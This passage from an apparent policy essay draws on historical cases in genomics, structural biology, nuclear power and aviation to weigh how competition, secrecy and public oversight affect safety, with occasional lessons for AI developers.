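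Williams used two methods to check whether the Celera genes had simply been less interesting to researchers. She followed the same genes over time to see whether research increased once Celera's rights ended, and she compared Celera genes that became public early with those that became public later. Among the Celera genes, signs of a gene's value before sequencing didn't predict when the public project would reach it, so the length of protection seems to have been close to random. She concluded that Celera's rights, which lasted at most two years, reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent. The effects were still visible in 2009.

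Williams takes Celera's entry into the race as given, so this finding doesn't show whether the company did more good than harm. If the Celera genes would otherwise have attracted a typical amount of work, a loss of 25 per cent on 6 per cent of genes would come to about 1.5 per cent of later work on all genes. If Celera brought the whole sequence forward by even several months, that gain could easily have outweighed the loss. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment might have been better than Celera's restrictions. For example, a government could have bought out Celera's rights and put the genes in the public domain, which would have rewarded the company without obstructing everyone else.

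Other early research suggested that intellectual property could hold back later work, by 30 per cent or more according to Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014). But *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that gene patents had no important effect on average. It compared later scientific research and commercial investment across genes claimed in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications. Simply comparing patented with unpatented genes would be misleading, because patented genes had already looked more valuable before they were patented.

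One way Sampat and Williams addressed this problem was to use differences between patent examiners, as Ouellette (2015) explains in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. Some examiners approve applications more readily than others, so similar genes can receive different patent decisions depending on who reviews the applications. If patents discouraged later work, genes whose applications went to lenient examiners should have attracted less of it.

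The two results are compatible because they concern different rights. Williams's first study wasn't about patents, as Written Description (2011), a blog on patent research, pointed out. Celera used contracts to control access to its data and stop users from passing it on, so nobody could add it to a shared database. A patent application discloses the sequence, and researchers can read it and build on it unless the owner objects. Firms that knew a Celera gene would soon be free may also have seen little point in negotiating a licence, and some may have moved on to other genes in the meantime. Neither study tested these explanations directly. If the difference in access explains the results, closed data does more harm to later research than legal ownership of information that everyone can see. Some individual patents could also have done a lot of damage that the average doesn't show.

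For AI, this suggests that a company might keep commercial rights over a safety method without doing much harm, as long as other researchers can read about the method and use it. A company would probably hinder research more if it published nothing, or if its terms stopped others from combining its data with their own.

### How rivals affect quality

The genome race had only two main competitors. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found a larger sample in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists usually grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and build a model of the protein's atoms from the resulting pattern. They deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held almost 150,000 structures by the end of the study period.

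Hill and Stein begin with a model of two scientists who may be working on the same protein without knowing how far the other has got. A scientist who spends time *m* on the work produces a structure of quality *Q*(*m*). The protein's scientific potential is *P*, and delay reduces the value of the result at a rate *r*. She receives a share *a* of the credit if she finishes first and a smaller share *b* if she finishes second. If her chance of finishing first is π, she chooses *m* to maximise

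e⁻ʳᵐ × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [π*a* + (1 − π)*b*]

Suppose six months of work produces a structure of quality 70, a year produces one of quality 90, and the delay itself does no harm. A scientist with no rival takes the year. Now suppose she has a rival, second place earns half the credit, and her chance of finishing first is 90 per cent after six months but only 40 per cent after a year. Multiplying quality by her expected share of the credit gives 70 × 0.95, or 66.5, for six months and 90 × 0.7, or 63, for a year, so she rushes.

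Doubling *P* would double both figures and leave her choice unchanged. In this model, a protein's importance affects the quality of the work only by attracting more rivals. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do worse work on more important proteins.

To test this, Hill and Stein needed to measure how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted how often other papers would cite each structure in its first three years, using only facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions are rough, explaining about 18 per cent of the variation in citations, but scientists also have to rely on rough predictions when they choose a project.

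Hill and Stein took their other measures from the archive's records. They counted a race when one team released a structure while another had already deposited its own version of nearly the same protein. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out the often lengthy work of growing crystals. They measured quality by combining three technical scores, which cover how detailed the data is, how well the model fits it, and how many implausible angles the model contains. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists can't exaggerate them.

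They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Among ordinary laboratories, the more promising proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, from a base of about 6 per cent. Scientists finished work on them about two and a half months faster, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The gap in quality remained when Hill and Stein compared different projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't fully explain it. The gap shrank by only about 10 per cent when they allowed for each protein's size, which is a good guide to how hard its structure is to solve.

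The most direct comparison gives weaker support, because structures that had been in a race were finished sooner but were of almost the same quality as others. Hill and Stein think this is because scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and many of those fears turn out to be unfounded. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more competition, with those of other organisms. The results suggest that a 3.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of a race lowers quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate holds only if competition is the only reason for the difference in quality, which is hard to prove, although human proteins were slightly less complex on average.

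A survey experiment avoids some of these difficulties. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told each of them that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but planned only 3.4 per cent fewer quality checks. Hill and Stein then surveyed 8,237 researchers across ten fields of science. Competition shortened the planned work in every field, and ten of the eleven estimates pointed to fewer checks. Scientists may not admit in a survey that they would skip checks, so the true effect on checking could be larger.

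### Groups with less reason to race

Hill and Stein's best evidence comes from structural genomics groups. From the early 2000s, these publicly funded groups tried to solve structures for as many kinds of protein as possible, partly to help other scientists solve related ones. They published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures in the study, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary laboratories, so being first mattered much less to them.

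Structural genomics groups and ordinary laboratories produced work of similar quality on the least promising proteins, but as the proteins' potential rose, quality fell much further in the ordinary laboratories. If the difficulty of important proteins were the only cause, quality should have fallen equally in both. The structural genomics groups spent almost two months longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on the promising ones.

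| Change from low-potential to high-potential proteins | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | about 2.5 months shorter | nearly 2 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | about 0.65 lower | about 0.26 lower |

The difference between the two groups, about 0.4 standard deviations, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition on quality. It accounts for a little over half of the decline in ordinary laboratories. They consider it cautious because the structural genomics groups published some papers and may have felt some competitive pressure too.

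The groups with less reason to race also shared their results sooner, taking an average of 0.6 years to go from X-ray data to deposit, compared with 1.7 years for ordinary laboratories. Much of this difference comes from writing papers, because scientists who want credit usually wait to deposit their data until they have a manuscript ready. Competition made ordinary laboratories hurry with the most promising proteins, but the credit system behind that competition also gave them a reason to withhold finished data.

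This is close to a test of mission-driven work against competitive work, but the groups also differed in other ways. Structural genomics groups chose smaller, less studied proteins and may have attracted different kinds of scientists. Hill and Stein reduce this problem by comparing how each group's work changed with a protein's potential, but the groups may still have chosen differently among the promising proteins. Their public funding also meant they didn't need to win customers or investors.

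Above all, these groups were open, since their purpose was to put protein structures into a public archive that checked the quality of everything it received. Their record therefore supports giving developers a mission and weakening the reward for being first, but not secrecy. It also doesn't show how a mission-driven company would behave if it had to raise money by staying ahead of its rivals.

The evidence on capability is mixed. Structural genomics groups deposited nearly 15,000 structures and made later ones easier to solve, but many proteins remained unsolved after 15 years. Ordinary laboratories concentrated on the proteins that other scientists most wanted to understand. If every laboratory had worked like a structural genomics group, the average structure might have been better, but some of the most useful ones might have come later.

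### Who repaired the poor structures

Other scientists later restored much of the quality lost to racing. When Hill and Stein replaced each original structure with the best version deposited since, about three-quarters of the loss disappeared. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to arrive, and the best version took 4.1. These delays matter because drug designers need precise structures, and about 35 per cent of those from ordinary laboratories were too blurred to meet a common standard for drug design.

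The repairs took a lot of work because a better structure usually needs new crystals and new X-ray data. Suppose a scientist needs a year to solve a structure well, but she rushes and publishes a poor version after six months. Someone else then spends a year doing it properly. Together they have spent 18 months on what the first scientist could have done in 12.

Hill and Stein estimate that such repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. The upper figure includes all 54,816 repeated structures at $160,000 each, even those that were no better than the original. The lower figure includes only 18,963 clear improvements at $80,000 each, but Hill and Stein still assume that none of those repeats would have been necessary without racing. The true cost is very uncertain, but even the lower figure is about half the estimated cost of the Human Genome Project.

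In both races, researchers with public or academic goals did much of the repair work. The Human Genome Project replaced its own rushed draft and sequenced the genes that Celera had restricted, and later teams of structural biologists redid poor structures. The biologists could do this because they could see in the archive which structures were poor, and a poor structure mostly stayed there until someone improved it.

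Many mistakes in AI can also be corrected later. If a model writes bad code, its developer can often fix the problem in the next version, probably for less than the cost of a new protein experiment. But if a system helps someone carry out an attack, a later version can't undo the harm. Repair is also harder if outsiders can't see a closed developer's test results, since they may not know that anything needs fixing.

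It would be easier to remove the reason to rush, and Hill and Stein suggest making the rewards for first and second place more equal. In the earlier example with a rival, if second place earned 80 per cent of the credit instead of half, taking the year would be worth 79 and rushing 69. In practice, those who come second receive 21 per cent fewer citations than winners, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), so the pressure to rush is milder than in the example. Some journals have tried to reduce it further by promising to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival has just published something similar.

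Structural biologists once had stronger protection from rivals. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other scientists usually left that protein alone, so the team could build its model without fear that another group would finish first. Teams still competed to grow the crystals, where success was uncertain and several attempts made it more likely, but not to build the model, where extra time improved quality. No public authority imposed this rule. It broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained, and scientists became secretive about what they were working on.

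## Secret programmes, regulators and markets in nuclear technology

Nuclear technology is a better test than protein structure research of how each arrangement handles serious danger, because scientists can redo a poor protein structure but nobody can recover radioactive material once it has spread. Secret government programmes built the first reactors and bombs, public regulators later supervised civilian power stations, and since the late 1990s many American reactors have sold their electricity in competitive markets.

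### A bomb in three years

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the strongest example of fast progress by a closed, mission-driven organisation. In 1942 its head, General Leslie Groves, chose an isolated site at Hanford, in Washington state, for the world's first plutonium factory. By July 1945 the project had made enough plutonium to test a bomb.

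Secrecy probably wasn't the main reason for this speed. The project had wartime funding, priority for scarce materials and many of the best physicists. It had no commercial rival, but its leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Secrecy may also have slowed the work, because Groves stopped many scientists from discussing it with colleagues elsewhere in the project.

The hurry put people near Hanford at risk. When workers dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, radioactive iodine escaped through tall chimneys. The simplest precaution was to store the fuel for a few months first, because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, but the Army wanted plutonium urgently. The federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) estimated that Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine from 1944 to 1947. When DuPont, the company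 operating the site, proposed a practice evacuation, Groves refused because he thought it would destroy the project's security.

Hanford's scientists did look for harm. In 1946 one of them posed as an expert from the Department of Agriculture and measured the iodine in farm animals' thyroids while their owners were distracted. The farmers cooperated without learning that there might be a danger.

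In 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over Hanford, and its advisers decided that wartime risks were no longer acceptable. By 1949 longer waits before processing the fuel, along with new equipment, had helped cut daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their wartime highs. Hanford was still secret at the time, so a closed organisation can reduce a danger that its own experts recognise.

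### The Green Run

In December 1949 the AEC and the Air Force suspended these precautions for a night. They wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium factories by the gases they released, but Hanford had become so clean that aircraft lost track of its emissions within two miles. Workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, instead of the usual 90 or more. A quarter of the iodine-131 remains after 16 days, and less than 0.05 per cent after 90. The workers also left off the scrubbers that normally removed about 90 per cent of the iodine.

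The experiment, called the Green Run, released about 7,800 curies of iodine. That was nearly twice the forecast, according to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Bad weather kept much of the cloud close to the ground, and iodine in some animals' thyroids reached about 80 times Hanford's limit. Nobody warned the residents, and the organisers didn't yet know that children could take in the iodine by drinking milk from cows on contaminated pasture.

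The government kept the Green Run release secret until 1986 and didn't declassify most of the test report until 1989. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded that the release's effects on public health were quite limited. The routine wartime releases were about eighty times as large in total, and residents had to wait just as long to hear about the risks from those.

ACHRE accepted that national security could justify hiding the purpose of such a test, but distinguished this from hiding the danger to people. Officials could have told residents to stay indoors without mentioning Soviet factories. An AI developer could likewise disclose that a model has a dangerous ability without publishing the method that produced it.

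### A shutdown system that could speed up the reactor

The Soviet RBMK reactor, the type that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, had a more serious hidden danger. Operators shut down a reactor by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. Most RBMK rods also had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does.

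When operators pulled such a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the reactor core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Fully reinserting the rod took 18 seconds, and on the way down the graphite pushed this water out before the absorbing part arrived. An emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core for a few seconds.

Engineers noticed the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its earlier account, the chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised to change the design. He never did, and nobody enforced a proposed limit on pulling the rods all the way out. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

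During a badly run test at Chernobyl, the operators withdrew almost all the control rods. The IAEA's advisers thought that shutting down the reactor in this state was probably a decisive factor in the explosion. The reactor had other faults that could have caused a similar accident, including a tendency to gain power when its cooling water boiled.

Secrecy only partly explains the Chernobyl accident. The staff didn't know what had caused an accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975, because the organisations running the plants didn't share such information. But the warning from Ignalina was sent out, and the plants didn't act on it. The Soviet Union had no independent regulator strong enough to make them act. State ownership didn't provide public oversight, because the state also wanted electricity from the reactors.

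Secrecy also misled the investigators. At a meeting in Vienna four months after the accident, Soviet scientists blamed the operators and didn't disclose the problem with the rods. Analysts abroad later suggested it, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. The IAEA's advisers then shifted much of the blame to the design, but still criticised the operators for changing the test as they went along. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who had supervised the test, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that explaining the danger to operators was no substitute for a reactor that met its design standards.

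### One agency with two jobs

The United States had a milder version of the Soviet problem. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made material for nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1948 the head of the AEC's working group on air pollution said that no limit on radioactive emissions "short of zero" should be considered satisfactory. The next year the agency helped carry out the Green Run, a deliberate release of radioactive material from the Hanford plutonium plant.

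Critics argued that an agency trying to build up an industry would hesitate to hold it back. Congress split the AEC in 1974, partly for this reason and partly because it wanted one agency to lead energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. One successor took over the development of nuclear power, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), became the safety regulator (Rothwell, 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*).

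The split gave responsibility for safety to an agency that didn't have to promote reactors, but it couldn't ensure that the agency was competent or independent-minded. Rothwell thinks rapid change in the industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed the NRC's staff. The campaign group POGO was harsher in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), arguing that the agency lacked the resources or the commitment to do its job and citing observers who thought the industry had captured it.

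### How nuclear companies inspect each other

In March 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partially melted down. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which concluded that following the rules wasn't enough. It called for strict public standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects its members' plants.

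The fullest description of INPO comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill. An INPO team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. A third of them were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks at the site and several more preparing and reviewing their findings.

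INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A 5 meant the plant would shut down, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

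The industry's mutual insurer added financial pressure by charging lower premiums to plants with better INPO grades. It also expected companies to remain in INPO or prove that they had found equally good oversight, so in practice they could not easily leave. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, which helped it attract inspectors who understood the plants as well as their operators did.

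INPO could embarrass a plant's owner, but its criticism got much of its force from the NRC, the public regulator, which alone could legally close a plant. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees sleeping at work. When the owner's response proved inadequate, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several senior executives lost their jobs.

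Companies accepted all this because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* traces the change to the shock of Three Mile Island, which made companies see badly run plants elsewhere as a threat to themselves. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same reason. In the race models, a developer ignores the danger it creates for others. Nuclear companies had a strong reason to object to the danger others created for them, and a way to do so.

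Having few secrets worth keeping from each other also helped these companies. Most were local monopolies when they founded INPO, and they used a small number of well-known reactor designs. The oil spill investigators heard that oil companies would be more reluctant to accept inspectors from rival firms, who might see valuable technology. AI companies would probably have the same worry about using each other's staff as inspectors, and might prefer the independent embedded evaluators Amodei proposed.

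American plants did improve. Emergency shutdowns became much less common, and a measure of collective radiation incidents fell to about a sixth of its level in the 1980s. The oil spill commission gave INPO part of the credit, for promoting a strong safety culture.

INPO shares its findings with plant operators but not with the public. In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry, so the information did not reach the public. For comparison, the NRC issued about 90 public notices a year.

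The regulator has since come to rely on INPO more openly. By April 2026, the NRC was planning to inspect plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, justified such plans by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another hoped to join that year, and three more said they might. A start-up that has never run a reactor has had less chance to see how INPO saves money by preventing shutdowns, and may regard it as extra bureaucracy. If the regulator cuts inspections because the industry inspects itself, companies outside INPO could get less oversight from both the regulator and the industry.

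### What happened when reactors entered the market

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that these owners would cut corners on safety to raise profits.

The economist Catherine Hausman (2014) tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* by comparing how safety changed at the reactors that were sold and at those that stayed with utilities. If incidents fell from 10 to 6 a year at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others, a national trend would explain two of the four fewer incidents, and the sale could explain the other two. She also accounted for differences in the reactors' size and technology.

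She found that safety, if anything, improved more at the sold reactors. They had fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and their workers received less radiation. Her estimates of the size of these effects are imprecise because such events are rare, but the direction was consistent across different versions of the analysis.

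Safety improved even though the reactors produced more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the same sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total.

Hausman suggests that the market made shutdowns more expensive for owners. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so once built, it makes money almost every hour it operates. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 a megawatt-hour above its running costs, each day offline loses $480,000. A fire or malfunction can close a reactor for weeks, so the owner has a good reason to prevent one. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers lost less money from a shutdown.

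This explanation depends on a regulator that stops owners from running unsafe reactors, because they could otherwise profit from doing so. Hausman warns that her result might not hold with weaker regulation, or at a plant close to permanent closure, whose owner has little future profit to lose. She also couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she assumed that plants with fewer small incidents were less likely to have one.

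The owners have the least incentive to prevent harm beyond the plant. American law limits what they must pay after a major accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* that after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, owners spent millions on pumps and generators to prevent meltdowns but nothing on filters that would reduce the harm to the public if one happened. The pumps protect the owner's reactor as well as the neighbours, whereas the filters would be needed only once the reactor was already lost. A report published by the campaign group Riverkeeper (2011) warned that changes in ownership were weakening the financial safeguards for accidents and for dismantling old plants.

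Competition between power stations also differs from a race to build powerful AI. A reactor's owner earns money for each hour of reliable operation and gains nothing by starting up before its competitors. Evidence from the sales therefore supports competition where customers pay for reliability and a regulator can stop unsafe work, but it doesn't show how competitors behave when the first to finish gets most of the reward.

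### What oversight cost

Hausman studied existing reactors, but oversight may have done more to hold back the construction of new ones. Rothwell notes that licensing slowed in the late 1970s after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and the accident at Three Mile Island. A 1971 court decision had already required environmental impact statements for new reactors.

Delay is expensive because a builder borrows heavily long before it sells any electricity. If a company has spent $4 billion on an unfinished plant and pays 8 per cent interest, another year adds $320 million even if the regulator requires no changes. Changes to a half-built plant cost even more, since workers may have to tear out what they have just installed.

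It is much harder to calculate how much of the industry's decline regulation caused. Interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, so some projects would have become unprofitable under any rules. Public fear also contributed, and the oil spill commission blamed the reaction to Three Mile Island for keeping the American industry from expanding for more than three decades. Better oversight might have led to more nuclear power by preventing that accident.

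Extra rules don't always make nuclear plants safer. Aaron Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation Seeking Safety Doing Harm*, argued that regulators kept adding safety devices without considering how they would interact, and that one device could stop another from working. This is a good argument against long lists of required equipment. It applies less to INPO, whose inspectors look at how the whole plant operates instead of working from a checklist.

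Inspecting working plants may have paid for itself. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and a 1998 MIT study linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and higher output. The executive has an interest in making this claim, but it fits the rise in both safety and generation at the reactors Hausman studied.

### When a secret organisation is safe

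The US Navy's submarine record suggests that secrecy and state ownership alone do not explain the poor safety at Hanford and Chernobyl. The Navy was also secretive, state-run and free of commercial rivals. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. In 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive, killing 129 people, and within 54 days the Navy had set up a new safety system called SUBSAFE. When the oil spill commission described the system in 2011, the Navy had lost no submarine certified under it.

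SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical group has approved, and a third group checks that everyone has followed the rules. Better technology must explain some of the improvement, but the Soviet reactor programme had no such separation, and its chief designer could promise to fix the rods and then leave them as they were.

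The Navy also had a reason to make its internal checks work, since an accident would kill its sailors and destroy its ship, but most of the iodine from Hanford's chimneys fell on people who had no say in how the plant operated. An organisation that suffers most of the harm from its own mistakes may be able to police itself in secret, but when outsiders suffer the harm, they need someone with the power to stop the work on their behalf. The operators at Chernobyl shared the danger with the public, but they didn't understand what was wrong with the rods, and the designers who did were not in the control room.

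## Competing airlines and manufacturers under public oversight

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that is competitive, innovative and safe. Airlines compete for passengers, and Boeing and Airbus compete to sell planes to the airlines, while public authorities approve the planes, license the pilots and investigate the crashes. The industry's good record could be due to competition, oversight or both. Two episodes help separate their effects. In 1978 the United States increased competition between airlines but kept its safety rules, and in the 2010s competition between the two manufacturers helped weaken the oversight.

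### How rare fatal accidents have become

Airlines had four fatal accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, according to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. That is 0.11 per million flights, down from 0.27 in 2024.

Fatal accidents are so rare that one year's figures are weak evidence about safety. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 even though fatal accidents fell, mainly because an Air India crash at Ahmedabad killed 260 people. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts differently and recorded eight fatal accidents in 2025, one more than the year before. Its five-year averages are more informative. They fell from one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–25, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*.

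Most of the improvement came earlier. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (1999), the economist Ian Savage found that passengers flew almost 35 times as many miles on American airlines in the mid-1990s as in the early 1950s, but about 110 died each year in both periods. The risk of death per mile therefore fell by about 97 per cent.

### How the safety system works

A manufacturer must first convince a public authority that its design is safe. In the United States, that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also approves the factory and each finished plane, and separately licenses airlines and pilots.

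Regulators usually limit each type of failure that could destroy a plane to one per billion flight hours. They based this limit on the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million hours. Faults in the planes' systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours. If a plane has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, each can account for only a hundredth of that, or one per billion hours. Nobody can test a plane for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and assumptions about what pilots will do.

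The National Transportation Safety Board, which has been fully independent of the FAA's parent department since 1975, investigates plane crashes. It can recommend changes but not impose them, and it often criticises the FAA as well as airlines and manufacturers. Under international rules, an investigation's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Slow investigations weaken the system, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that the airlines' association is worried about delays.

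To learn without waiting for crashes, aviation also collects reports of mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974 a TWA plane descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded by setting up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over and started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, and its analysts may phone to ask for details. They then remove anything that would identify the person, add the report to a public database and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards.

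People who report a violation within ten days also get some protection. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it will normally waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or people with a recent violation on their record.

Reports like these are better for finding hazards than for comparing companies, since a careful airline may report more of its mistakes than a careless one. Airlines also pool data from flight recorders and staff reports, with names removed, so that one airline can learn from a problem at another. They lose little by sharing because, as Savage notes in a later study, they rarely compete openly on safety. The reports that NASA collects are also public, unlike INPO's findings in the nuclear industry.

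Not every country runs its part of the system well. The average score in ICAO's audits of national safety oversight was 69 per cent in 2025. The main weaknesses included too few qualified staff and failure to fix known problems.

### What happened after deregulation

Until 1978 a federal board decided which American airlines could fly a route and what they could charge. Congress then began removing these controls but left the FAA's safety rules in place. Critics expected airlines to spend less on maintenance and training.

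Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reported that airlines' accident rate per departure was 54 per cent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. The rate stayed close to the earlier downward trend, although it was slightly above it in the last four years.

Using data up to 1996, Savage found that deaths per mile had kept falling, at least until a run of bad crashes in the mid-1990s. But the accident rate had been level since about 1980 and was well above where its earlier trend would have put it. He thought the main reason was that safety technology stopped improving quickly once airlines had replaced propeller planes with jets, and the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still in service. He thought blaming deregulation was a stretch, but nobody can know whether regulated airlines would have bought safer planes sooner.

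More direct evidence of skimping is hard to find. Rose cites a study of established airlines in which accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 per cent, a larger drop than for accidents overall. In another study, airlines waited longer between engine overhauls after deregulation, but engines were no more likely to shut down.

New airlines had a worse record on fatal accidents than established ones. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death was one in 870,000 flights on new airlines and one in 11.8 million on established ones. But only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, with one fatal accident each, and most studies that counted all accidents, not just fatal ones, found new airlines no worse.

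Savage roughly estimated how many deaths deregulation caused each year. He attributed 1.3 to new airlines, 2.5 to airlines in financial trouble, and between 5 and 8 to the replacement of jets by small commuter planes, for a total of 9 to 12. He also estimated that cheaper and more frequent flights prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year because people flew instead of driving. Deregulation probably saved lives overall, but mostly because flying was already much safer than driving.

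The FAA's inspections don't fully explain the good record. The number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and the agency admitted it had mostly neglected routine checks while dealing with new applicants. Savage thinks the country may have been lucky.

### Profits and accidents

Competition could still harm safety by leaving some airlines short of money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She estimated how each airline's accident rate depended on its operating profit margin in the previous year, controlling for factors such as experience, flight length and foreign or Alaskan routes. She used the previous year's margin so that losses caused by a crash would not be mistaken for its cause.

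Airlines with margins 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had about 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was imprecise and significant only at the 10 per cent level. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it probably doesn't just reflect good managers who produce both profits and safety.

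The effect of margins on accidents seemed to be concentrated in smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. There were too few accidents to confirm this difference, but reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 supported it. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may differ because they can raise money more easily or because the FAA supervises them more closely.

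Her study is about profits, so it can't show whether deregulation was a mistake. Savage points out that three-quarters of her data came from before 1978, when richer airlines may have bought safer jets sooner. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University later studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found, according to BYU, that they were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past.

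Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, examined competition more directly, using monthly American data from 1990 to 2014. Accidents and serious incidents tended to fall when the market became more concentrated, but the result wasn't significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Costs had a clearer effect, and when fuel prices rose by 10 per cent, accidents and incidents rose by 8 to 9 per cent three months later.

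Pressure on costs therefore looks like a bigger danger than the number of competitors, although competition can add to that pressure. Customers do little to offset it. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, Rose reports, a third of travellers who would otherwise have booked a DC-10 avoided it for the first two weeks, but within eight weeks bookings were within 10 per cent of normal. Other research she cites found that a fatal accident cut an airline's stock market value by only about $12 million on average, in 1990 dollars.

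### The Boeing 737 MAX

Manufacturers race each other more than airlines do, because an airline that chooses a new plane may keep it for decades. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new plane, but in July 2011 American Airlines, one of its most important customers, agreed to buy hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead, which was quicker.

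The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The software relied on a single sensor, so if that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly force the plane into a dive.

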